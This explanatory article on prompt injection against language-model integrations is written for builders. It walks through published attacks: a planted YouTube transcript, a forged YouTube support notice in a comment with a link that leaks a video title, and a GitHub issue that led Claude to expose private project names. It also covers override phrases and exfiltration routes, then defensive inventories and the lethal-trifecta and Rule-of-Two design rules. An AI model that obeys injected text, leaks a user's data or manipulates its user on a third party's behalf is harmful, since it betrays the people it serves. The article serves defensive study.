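# Prompt injection and plugin abuse in language-model applications that read comments and other outside content

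## Why a language model can obey text it was asked to summarise

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Developers now connect these models to other software so that the models can work on text nobody typed into a chat window. A browser add-on summarises the comments under a video, a shop's AI assistant answers questions from customer reviews, and an email client drafts replies to incoming messages. An integration is a language model together with its content sources and tools. A plugin is an add-on that connects a model to outside content or services, or adds a model to a website.

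Much of this outside content is untrusted, meaning someone other than the user or the developer can write or change it. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* counts user-generated content, data from third-party web pages and shared files as untrusted, because a model may follow commands inside the data instead of analysing them.

Security researchers use the term prompt injection for cases where a model follows text as an instruction when the developer meant the model to treat it as data. A viewer can attempt this by posting a comment addressed to the summariser instead of other viewers, which takes no more effort than posting any other comment. Whether it works depends on the model and on how the developer built the integration, and the damage depends on what the integration can access.

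### One request, from the click to the answer

Suppose the owner of a video channel has installed a plugin and clicks a button marked "summarise my comments". The developer has already written a system prompt, standing instructions that tell the model what its job is and which tools it has. The click adds the owner's request. The plugin's code then fetches the latest two hundred comments from the video site as a list, each with an author's name and a date.

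Up to this point the software keeps the three kinds of text in separate variables, and a programmer could easily print out which sentence came from whom. The code then combines the instructions, conversation and fetched content into the context, which is all the text the model receives at once. Current interfaces usually label each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) to show the model where it comes from. The developer may put the comments under the tool label or paste them below the user's request. The software then converts everything, including the role labels, into a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text that each correspond to a number.

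Here the boundary between instruction and data disappears. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the output is complete. Sentences from the system prompt and the 140th comment go through the same computation. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a trade conference that the system prompt, user query and retrieved content form a single token sequence, and that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges within it.

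The model usually outputs a summary, but it can also output a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as send an email or delete a comment. The model writes the name of the tool and the details, and the software carries out the request with whatever permissions the channel owner granted when installing the plugin. The software then adds the tool's result to the context, and the model continues from there. A hostile comment can therefore spoil the summary, for example by getting the model to leave out every complaint, or cause the software to take an action.

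Developers call a system an agent when the model keeps information over many turns, makes plans and changes things through tools. Chu (2026) uses roughly this definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu points out that an attacker's text can enter an agent's long-term memory during one task and influence an unrelated task weeks later.

Retrieval from a stored knowledge base has a similar effect. The software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and pastes the best matches into the context. A malicious review can sit in the collection until someone asks a question that retrieves it, and attackers can plan for that question. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described how the security firm Aim Labs did this in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's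 office assistant. The attack was an email with several sections, each headed as a guide to a staff matter such as leave of absence, so that an ordinary question about leave would retrieve the email and the instructions in it. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by June 2025.

### Who attacks whom

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a text that told it to print a taunt instead, and it printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but it printed the taunt again. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw because companies were already building products that joined their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment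 start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

These were direct prompt injections, in which the user is also the attacker and the developer who wrote the instructions loses control. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places the text in content that the application fetches. The user is the victim and may never see the text. The comment summariser is exposed to indirect injection. Its user, the channel owner, has every reason to want an honest summary.

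Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, a habit Willison (2024) complained about. By his definitions, reproduced in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon, while prompt injection attacks an application and depends on it combining trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters to builders because an injection can cause harm without involving forbidden content. Forwarding an email is harmless in itself, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse to do it.

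Jailbreaking and prompt injection can still occur together. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", Greshake, Endres and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but followed such text when it came from a web page.

In their account, an attacker plants instructions where an integration is likely to read them. When a user who has no part in the attack later asks the model for something, the application fetches the planted text along with other content. If the model has tools, it can then use them to send information to the attacker or do things the user never requested. Without tools, it can still influence the user through what it writes. The attacker can plant the text passively, on a public page or in a social media post that a search may later retrieve, or actively, for example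 by sending an email. A user can also introduce the text by copying a passage from the attacker's site into a chat.

To test this, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes, and every tool returned prepared content, so that nothing touched a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, by hiding text in the code of a web page that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read. Several of the results still describe what builders worry about:

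- In the mock email client, an injected message led the model to read the address book and send the message on, where it could reach other models that process incoming mail.
- In the version with stored notes, the model saved part of the injected text. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and then it followed the text again.
- In one chat session the injection set only a goal, to draw out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The model worked out the conversation for itself, asking a supposed journalist about plans for the next day, then about work, then about pen names.

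These demonstrations did not include success rates and used models that have long been out of use. They show that the attack was possible in 2023 but provide little evidence of how often it would work now. Even in 2023, injections in code comments aimed at the programming assistant GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

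Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's username between quotation marks in an SQL command. A visitor can then enter text that closes the quotation early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes a table, and the database runs it.

Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the username belongs, and sends the username separately. The database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never reads it as a command, however cleverly it is written.

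In September 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but text in the input field could still take it over. Goodside suggested putting untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, got past that with text that imitated the end of the quotation and the start of a new task. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build with the existing design of language models.

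In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article calls the comparison between the two dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. He concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Filters that detect attacks, markings that label part of the text as data, and training in an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by role, are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

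The role label is the closest thing a prompt has to a parameter. Willison quotes researchers who studied what they call role confusion. They reworded attack texts to look less like the writing a model associates with a particular role label. A human reader would take the two versions to mean the same, but average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. Willison's example is a jailbreak about drug manufacture, so neither figure estimates how often a hostile comment would succeed. But the drop suggests that models identify a text's source partly by its style, which an attacker controls.

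David C's argument is about guarantees. It doesn't imply that models obey every instruction they come across, or that training cannot make them much better at ignoring the wrong ones. A model that resists 99 injected comments in 100 is a better product than one that resists 50. But it still lacks the guarantee that a parameterised query provides, and an attacker who can post comments can post many of them.

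### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with an old class of flaw called the confused deputy. The deputy is a program that acts for others, and it becomes confused when someone with less authority tricks it into using its own on their behalf. The commenter under the video cannot open the channel owner's mailbox, but the plugin perhaps can, because the owner connected it, so the commenter tries to get the plugin to do it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. A language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", because the request and the material reach it in the same stream.

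A case from May 2025 shows the pattern. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers a connector that lets a language model read and change a user's projects, both public and private. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner posted an issue, a public note that anyone can leave, on one user's public project. As Willison recounts, they asked in it for a description of the author, including a list of everything else the author was working on. The user then told the model, Anthropic's Claude, to look at the issues. Claude read the note, looked through the user's projects and proposed a public code change that named the private projects. Security researchers call this exfiltration, sending private data to someone who should not have it. Claude did this using its legitimate access to the account, which the attackers never gained themselves.

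An assistant's authority can include its user's trust and its knowledge of the user's preferences, as well as access to files. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a seller could use that trust and knowledge. The seller could write only the content attached to its own product, knew nothing about the user and gained no new permissions. Its injected text contained general instructions to keep the product in view, connect it to the user's known needs and offer help with the next step. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's older GPT-5 model, filled in the personal details itself. The researchers paired it with six models that played the user in three test environments. The share of episodes in which the simulated user approved the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

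Real shoppers may be warier than simulated ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a read-only assistant for reviews is safe just because it cannot send or delete anything. As Wang and colleagues put it, permission to publish a product page doesn't give a seller authority over the customer's assistant.

### How OWASP ranks the problem in 2026

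The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of the most serious software risks, published a new top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions. This time OWASP (2026) also checked its experts' opinions against thousands of recorded incidents, and the two differed sharply on prompt injection. It would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

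OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if few attackers had tried so far or if most victims had failed to notice. Some injections may also be recorded under the harm they caused, such as a data leak. The first-place ranking is best read as practitioners' judgement about what could happen. OWASP's category is also wider than Willison's. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the category covers any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

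The rest of the list matches the steps of the comment request fairly closely. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, lists the disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, has risen from sixth place to third. The exposure of hidden context such as system prompts is eighth, and weaknesses in the stored collections that retrieval searches are ninth. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover a system prompt, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

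For prompt injection, OWASP recommends that developers expect the model's instruction boundary to fail at some point and that they limit in advance what the model may do and where its output can go.

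## Two attacks through video pages: transcripts in 2023, comments in 2026

A summariser of video pages may read the title, the description, the transcript and the comments. The video's owner can edit the transcript, and almost any viewer can add a comment. Researchers have attacked real products through both. In 2023 the attacker owned the video, and the victim was someone who asked ChatGPT to summarise it. In 2026 a viewer's comment changed the answer that YouTube's assistant gave to the video's owner.

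### The VoxScript transcript, May 2023

OpenAI began releasing plugins for ChatGPT to the public on 12 May 2023. One of them, VoxScript, fetched the transcripts and descriptions of YouTube videos so that ChatGPT could answer questions about videos it could not watch. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger took a 30-second trailer for one of his own talks and added a few lines to the end of its transcript. He marked them as new and important instructions, and told the model to print a sentence saying the injection had succeeded, introduce itself as a genie and finish with a joke. Nobody says these lines in the video, and few viewers open a transcript.

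Rehberger then asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to summarise the video, and it followed the added lines. In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, on his blog Embrace the Red, he wrote that whoever owns the transcript takes control of the chat session and can give the model a new identity and objective. He tried the same video on Google's chatbot Bard, but it failed to load the transcript and made things up instead, so the test doesn't show whether Bard would have resisted the injection. On 15 May, Willison linked to Rehberger's post in a short note of the same title and called the attack the first example he had seen "in the wild" of prompt injection against a ChatGPT plugin. The attack worked on a real product open to the public, but it was carried out by a researcher and did no harm beyond a joke.

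Two other people soon repeated the test on Rehberger's video and got different results. In *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4*, Losey (2023) describes running it several times on 18 and 19 May. The genie appeared and told the same joke every time, but the sentence announcing success never appeared. In *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Tom's Hardware editor-in-chief Avram Piltch reported that the injection worked in about 20% of his attempts, and even then he usually got the joke without the genie.

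Neither tester gave an exact number of attempts, and a model's output varies from one run to the next. The plugin or the model may also have changed between their tests. In both accounts, ChatGPT followed some of the injected instructions and ignored others, so any single success rate depends on what the tester counts as success.

Piltch also edited the transcripts of his own site's videos to test what the attack could do. It worked without the heading about important instructions. The inserted text could work at the top or bottom of the transcript, but ChatGPT acted on it only at the end of the summary. He got ChatGPT to tell a joke and, with another video, to add lyrics from the song used in the "Rickroll" prank. He could not get it to print a chosen phrase, use emojis, tell a particular kind of joke or skip the summary.

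The attack failed altogether with Video Insights, another plugin that read YouTube videos, and with two plugins for summarising PDF files, Chat WithPDF and AskYourPDF. Piltch suggested that those plugins might have had better security or that he might not have found the right wording and formatting, but his tests don't show which explanation is right. Similarly, a builder who tries an injection written for someone else's product and sees it fail can't tell whether their own product is more secure or the injection needs different wording or formatting.

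Losey thought someone had patched the flaw soon after his tests, though he didn't say who or how. The 20% figure doesn't apply to current models. The case is still a useful early record of how uneven these attacks can be and how little access they need, since Rehberger changed only a transcript that belonged to him.

### The Ask Studio comment, May 2026

By 2026 creators could summarise their comments without an outside plugin. YouTube (2025) announced Ask Studio in September 2025 as an "AI-powered partner" inside YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels. According to Google's help page, *Learn about Ask Studio in YouTube Studio*, the assistant uses data from the creator's channel to analyse how videos perform, suggest ideas and summarise comments. Creators can type a question or click a suggested prompt, such as "Summarise comments". Most creators worldwide have access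 to Ask Studio.

javoriuski (2026), in *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, described an attack on Ask Studio that began with nothing more than a comment. After a few attempts, the researcher found wording that worked. The comment posed as a message from YouTube support staff, and it asked that any summary of the comments begin with an important notice from YouTube.

The creator then triggers the attack through normal use, by opening the comments tab in YouTube Studio and clicking one of the suggested prompts. According to javoriuski, this click feeds all the comments to the model, so the creator doesn't have to type anything or think to ask about comments. Ask Studio's answer opened with the attacker's notice, formatted like the rest.

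Posing as support staff was a well-chosen disguise because Ask Studio also handles support questions, including those about policy strikes and appeals over advertising income. Creators can also ask it to connect them to a human agent, and Google's help page already mentioned conversations with human agents on 30 May 2026, the month of the post. A creator who has used the assistant for support might well expect official notices there. However, the same page's list of common questions still states that the tool won't connect creators to YouTube support.

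A creator might notice a strange comment before the attack worked. To avoid this, javoriuski wrote, an attacker could first post something harmless, such as "Nice video!", and later replace it with the instructions. YouTube notifies creators of new comments but, according to the post, not of later edits.

javoriuski reported the fake notice to Google, which declined to treat it as a security bug. The researcher then wrote a version that took data out of the channel. This comment asked for the same notice, followed by a link inviting the creator to verify something. It also asked the model to write the title of one of the channel's videos into the link's web address. When somebody opens a link, the browser sends the full address to the server that hosts the site, which is why links are a common way to leak data from an integration. The creator clicked, and javoriuski's server received a request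 containing a video title. Google's answer, according to the post, was that this was still not a bug.

### Did a private title leak?

In the post, javoriuski reports receiving "the video title" but never says that the video was private. The headline refers to private videos, and javoriuski argues that their titles can give away unreleased work, unannounced projects and sensitive personal material. But the injected comment requested only the title of a video on the channel, without specifying a private one. Any public video's title, which anyone can read by visiting the channel, would have satisfied that request.

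The claim about private videos rests on javoriuski's inference that Ask Studio can see all of a channel's private videos because it works inside the creator's account. Google's help page shows that the product can process private videos, since it invites creators to select draft, private or unlisted videos and get feedback before publishing. In that feature, though, the creator chooses which video to share. The model may or may not have the titles of other private videos when the creator only clicks a prompt about comments.

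The title that reached javoriuski's server doesn't show whether Ask Studio can read the titles of private videos. The software may have supplied each comment together with the title of its video, which wouldn't be private, since strangers can only comment on videos they can watch. In that case the model could have filled in the link without access to private titles. It's also quite possible that Ask Studio looks up the whole channel and would have returned a private title if asked for one. A tester could check this fairly easily by giving a private video on their own channel an unusual title, asking for that title in the injected comment, and seeing whether it arrives at the server. Even a positive result would show only that titles leak, whereas the headline suggests that the videos themselves do.

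Other gaps make it hard to say how serious the attack is in practice. It took "a few attempts" to find a comment that worked, but the post doesn't report how often that comment worked afterwards or how many other comments were on the channel. A popular video can have many thousands of comments, and Ask Studio might pass only some of them to the model. Losey and Piltch got very different results from identical text in 2023, so even several successful runs are weak evidence that the attack is reliable.

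The post describes the editing trick as something an attacker could do, but doesn't report a run in which an edited comment triggered the attack. javoriuski's statement that the creator never sees the comment seems a little strong, because the attack starts in the comments tab, where the comment is displayed. The creator would probably miss an old comment far down a long list, but might notice one near the top.

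None of this undermines the main finding. In May 2026 an assistant built by one of the leading AI companies put a stranger's words at the top of its answer because someone claiming to be support staff had asked it to in a comment.

### Google's refusal and its bounty rules

Google's response is public only through the summary in javoriuski's post. According to the post, Google said that the fake notice was not a security bug, that the attack "required social engineering" and that the company would not track it. Social engineering means manipulating a person, rather than a machine, into doing what the attacker wants.

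javoriuski objected that social engineering involves tricking a user into trusting the attacker. Here the creator has no dealings with the commenter and trusts Google's own assistant, which creators have every reason to do.

This definition is too narrow. A thief who phones someone pretending to be their bank is also exploiting trust in somebody else, and most security specialists would call that social engineering. Google therefore has a point about the link, which leaks nothing until a person believes the notice and clicks. But its response leaves out how the notice got there. The injection succeeded before anyone had to deceive the creator, when Google's product put the forged notice in an answer the creator had asked for. Most of the usual signs of phishing, such as an unfamiliar address or a warning from the mail service, were therefore missing.

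Google's bounty rules, which set out the flaws it pays outside researchers to report, can be used to test both positions. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a separate programme for AI products in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). They asked people to use the feedback tools inside each product, rather than the programme, to report concerns about the content a model produces.

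Google's AI bug bounty programme probably pays for reports of harm caused by a prompt injection, but not for reports showing only that a model followed one. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but that attacks that "leak sensitive information without user approval" are in scope. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo also told the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026 that the programme covers the exfiltration of sensitive data through indirect prompt injection.

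On that reading, the fake notice alone has a weak claim, because it changed nothing in the creator's account and took no data out of it. The closest category is phishing. SecurityWeek describes this as the persistent injection of HTML, the code that lays out web pages, into what other users see on a Google-branded site, with no "user-generated content" warning. The attack must also be convincing. The fake notice fits much of this description, because the comment stays in place, the victim is another user and the post mentions no warning on the answer. But the comment contained no HTML. The version with the link comes closer, since the chat window displayed the model's text as a working link, though Google may not count that as injecting code.

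The link fits better under the category for leaks, if the title was sensitive and the creator had not approved its release. A private video's title is very likely sensitive, though a public video's title plainly is not. Google has protected unreleased videos before. *Exploiting YouTube's Permission Model* (prakhar0x01, 2025) reported a flaw, since fixed by Google, that let people whom a channel had engaged only to edit subtitles open its unreleased videos and see its viewing figures. Google's general bounty rules also cover flaws on youtube.com that substantially affect the confidentiality of user data.

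javoriuski has the stronger argument about approval. A creator who clicks a link to verify an official notice has agreed to open a page, but doesn't know that the address contains a title from the channel. Still, requiring a click makes the attack weaker. Rehberger had earlier found a leak in Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, that required no click because it used images, which browsers load automatically. He thanked Google on his blog, Embrace the Red, for fixing it in 2024.

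Google weighed such differences in its earlier criteria for AI products, which the October 2025 programme replaced. Under the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the reward depended on an attack's impact and probability. Probability depended partly on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. The panel could also pay less for attacks that required "unusual user interaction". An attacker needs almost nothing to post a comment, and clicking a link is hardly unusual, but an alert creator could notice an unfamiliar web address in the link.

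SecurityWeek does not name Ask Studio among the products in the programme's two higher tiers, so it presumably belongs with Google's other AI integrations, unless one of the programme's exceptions applies. The top reward in that tier for a leak of sensitive data is $10,000.

Google could therefore reasonably decline to pay a bounty, because the post doesn't show a sensitive title leaving the channel. A demonstration with a private title would be much harder to reject. The decision not to track the problem at all is harder to defend, whatever the bounty rules allow. Five months earlier, in Google's testimony to the US Congress, Hansen (2025) had described indirect prompt injection as a threat that calls for several layers of protection, including checks on a model's output. Such checks should catch a reply that opens with a commenter's forged notice, followed by a link to an unknown site.

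javoriuski's proposed fix works at an earlier stage: Google should treat comments as untrusted data and pass them to the model with clear role boundaries, though role labels offer no guarantee.

By early December 2026, Google had announced no fix and made no easily found public statement about the report. The company may have changed the model or its filters without saying so, so the attack may no longer work. YouTube is still developing the product. *YouTube enables simultaneous queries in Ask Studio* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 29 November that creators could now start a new query while the assistant was still working on the last one. As of 23 November, the help page advised creators to use discretion because the quality and accuracy of answers may vary, but it did not warn them that a comment could contain instructions for the assistant.

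## Listing what an integration reads, knows and can do

The dispute over Ask Studio depended on facts that outsiders could not establish, such as which video titles the assistant could read. A builder can write an inventory to establish such facts about their own integration before anyone attacks it. This requires access to the code and to the list of permissions the user granted, but no attack text.

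### What it reads

The inventory starts with one line for every source of text that can enter the model's context. On each line, the builder records who can write to the source, whether they can change the text later and whether the application keeps a copy.

The first entry, what the integration reads, should name the least trusted person with write access to that content. It should also include small fields that look like labels, such as display names. Commenters choose their own display names, so if the code passes them to the model along with the comments, an attacker has a second place to put instructions.

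Later changes matter because a check on a new comment doesn't cover them, and javoriuski's suggestion of posting something harmless first relies on that gap. Deleting the original may also leave copies behind. If a shop has indexed its reviews for retrieval, a malicious review can keep reaching the model after a moderator has removed it from the product page.

This inventory describes an imaginary assistant that later examples also use. The assistant is set up for a video channel that receives 10,000 comments a month, 5 of which contain injections. It summarises comments, can read the titles of unpublished videos, posts replies in the channel's name and shows links in its answers.

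| Source | Who can write to it | Can they change it later? | Does a copy remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Anyone with an account on the video site | Yes | On the site, and in any index the plugin builds |
| Commenters' display names | Each commenter | Yes | Alongside the comments |
| Video titles, published or not | The owner and anyone who helps to manage the channel | Yes | On the site |
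| The owner's requests | The owner | No | In the conversation history |
| Earlier summaries, if the plugin saves them | The model, working from comments | Only if the plugin rewrites them | Until the owner deletes them |

The saved summaries in the last row are easy to misclassify because they sit in the owner's account and look like the owner's data, even though strangers influenced their wording. A summary of conversation history can likewise include an injection, according to a passage Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Builders should therefore treat a model's summary of untrusted content as untrusted.

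### What it knows, what it can do and where its output goes

The next item on the list is all the private data the model could obtain through its tools, whether or not the feature needs it. In the GitHub case, the user asked only about public issues, but the connector could also open private projects.

The list of actions should likewise start from the permissions granted. A permission to post replies may also allow the plugin to delete comments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. A builder can list what the credential allows alongside what the feature needs, and start by removing the excess permissions.

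Finally, the builder lists every path by which output can leave. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes these paths as almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data. The request might come from calling another service, loading an image or the user clicking a link. The channel assistant's two paths are public replies, which anyone can read as soon as they are posted, and links, which leak nothing until the owner clicks them. Other integrations may have less obvious paths, such as a weekly summary sent by email or a log that a contractor can open.

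### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A finished inventory can be long, and two short rules help a builder to find the dangerous combinations in it. Willison published the first in June 2025. An attacker can easily steal data, he argued, from a system that combines all of the following, which he called the lethal trifecta:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images controlled by an attacker could reach the model
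- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

By then he had collected dozens of examples. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. But people who connect tools from different suppliers can recreate the combination themselves, and no single vendor can then fix it for them. He advised those users to avoid the combination entirely.

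Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
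- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or placing an order. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. Under Meta's rule, if a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must validate them in another reliable way.

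The Rule of Two covers every system that has the trifecta and some that don't. Suppose an assistant reads public comments and the owner's private notes, and can delete comments but cannot send anything out. It lacks the trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties because deleting a comment changes state. But Meta accepts human supervision as a remedy, whereas Willison told users to avoid the trifecta.

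A system with only two of the properties can still do harm under either rule. Meta's diagram labels each overlap of two properties "Safe" and the centre "Danger", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison objected to the "Safe" label in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and again on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as simonw. He wrote that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state can do harm without access to private data. He added that making an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

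He's right about the diagram, but in the text Meta promises only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and it excludes lesser outcomes such as misinformation in an answer. Which consequences have the highest impact depends on the product. Many channel owners would probably rather leak a video title than have their assistant post a scam to their subscribers, and the scam needs only A and C. A and B alone can also lead to harm, as in the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the seller's text exploited the assistant's knowledge of the user.

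### Scoring the channel assistant

The full version of the channel assistant fails both rules. The table shows what happens when the builder removes abilities one at a time, and then removes both of the abilities that can send data out.

| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an injected comment might still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Present | A, B and C: needs supervision | An unpublished title appears in a public reply or inside a link |
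| No unpublished titles | Absent | A and C: passes | The channel posts a scam; the owner sees a malicious link |
| No replies | Present | A, B and C: needs supervision | A title leaks when the owner clicks a link |
| No links | Present | A, B and C: needs supervision | A title appears in a public reply |
| No replies or links | Absent | A and B: passes | The summary omits complaints or opens with a false notice |
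| No comments | Absent | B and C: passes | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise comments |

Removing only replies or only links changes neither score, because the other path stays open. The inventory therefore needs to list each outbound path on its own line. A builder who had listed only "communicates externally: yes" might disable replies and assume that the integration could no longer send data out.

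Removing access to unpublished titles is probably the best first step, since the assistant doesn't need them to summarise comments. The assistant would then pass both rules, but it could still reply publicly in the channel's name. The owner could approve each reply before it goes out, and Meta counts this kind of control. In its example, an email assistant has only A and B if it sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

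Approval works only if the owner reads what they approve. If the assistant answered one comment in ten, the owner would have about 1,000 replies a month to check, or more than 30 a day. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

A builder can also keep all the abilities but use them in separate sessions, so that comments and unpublished titles never share a context. Saved summaries could defeat this, because an injection copied into a summary in one session could reach the model in the next. Meta's wording doesn't make clear whether saving to the agent's own memory counts as changing state, so a cautious builder would assume that it does.

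### How often strangers plant instructions

The inventory shows what damage is possible, but not how likely it is. The figure of 5 injections in 10,000 comments is an assumption, and there seems to be no published count of injections in video comments. The closest evidence comes from the wider web.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) reports a search of roughly half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts and looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variations on a few patterns such as telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. It found 27,860 matches. The researchers removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such phrases, which left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages.

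The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 15,387 because it includes 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched those services specifically for injections, so only the Common Crawl figures give a rough idea of how common injections are, which is about one affected page in 124,000.

Site operators put 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often where only software would read them. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from user interactions such as comments, on 127 pages across 81 hosts.

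Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 injected instructions. Of these, 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from automated collection, and 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce rubbish. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. One injection can have several purposes. For a builder whose product summarises reviews, the most relevant are probably the 502 injections, on 85 hosts, meant to produce a positive review.

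The 220 comments are a minimum, and the true number could be much higher. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and probably most video comments. A keyword search also misses injections in languages other than English, text inside images, disguised wording and unlisted phrasing. The Ask Studio comment was written to look like a notice from support staff, and a search for commands to disregard instructions could easily have missed a similar comment.

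Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for phrases that try to replace the model's task outright, and 99% of the injections they found did this. The figure covers only injections that their list of phrases could find. They suggested that defenders look for this pattern first, but a filter built around it might do little against injections worded more politely.

Even an accurate average injection rate would be a poor predictor for one channel, because an attacker who targets that channel can post five injected comments in a few minutes, however rare injections are elsewhere.

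### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these texts work. They took 100 different injections, each on a page where they had found it, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising.

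When the researchers reduced the page to plain text, the models complied in 3.9% of trials. The rate was 8% for the three smallest models and between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other groups, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In formats that kept some of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The researchers' explanation is that models can use the structure to tell that a piece of text was hidden from human readers, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the article.

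Some of the drop occurred because full web pages were too long for some models, which failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of trials with the page's HTML and 25.8% with the complete server response. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML compliance rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so the gap remains. But the failures were most common among small models, which were also the easiest to mislead, so the fairest comparison is with the fourth format, a compact description of the page as a browser displays it. Compliance with that format was also 1.1%, and only 3.5% of trials had errors.

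The lower figures probably don't apply to comments, because a comment is in plain view and gives the model no sign that someone tried to hide it. The plain-text rates are closer to the channel assistant's situation. If each of the month's 5 injections had an independent 3.9% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked that month would be roughly 18%. At 8% each, it would be roughly 34%. Over a year, with 60 injections, even the 3.9% rate would give about a 91% chance of at least one success.

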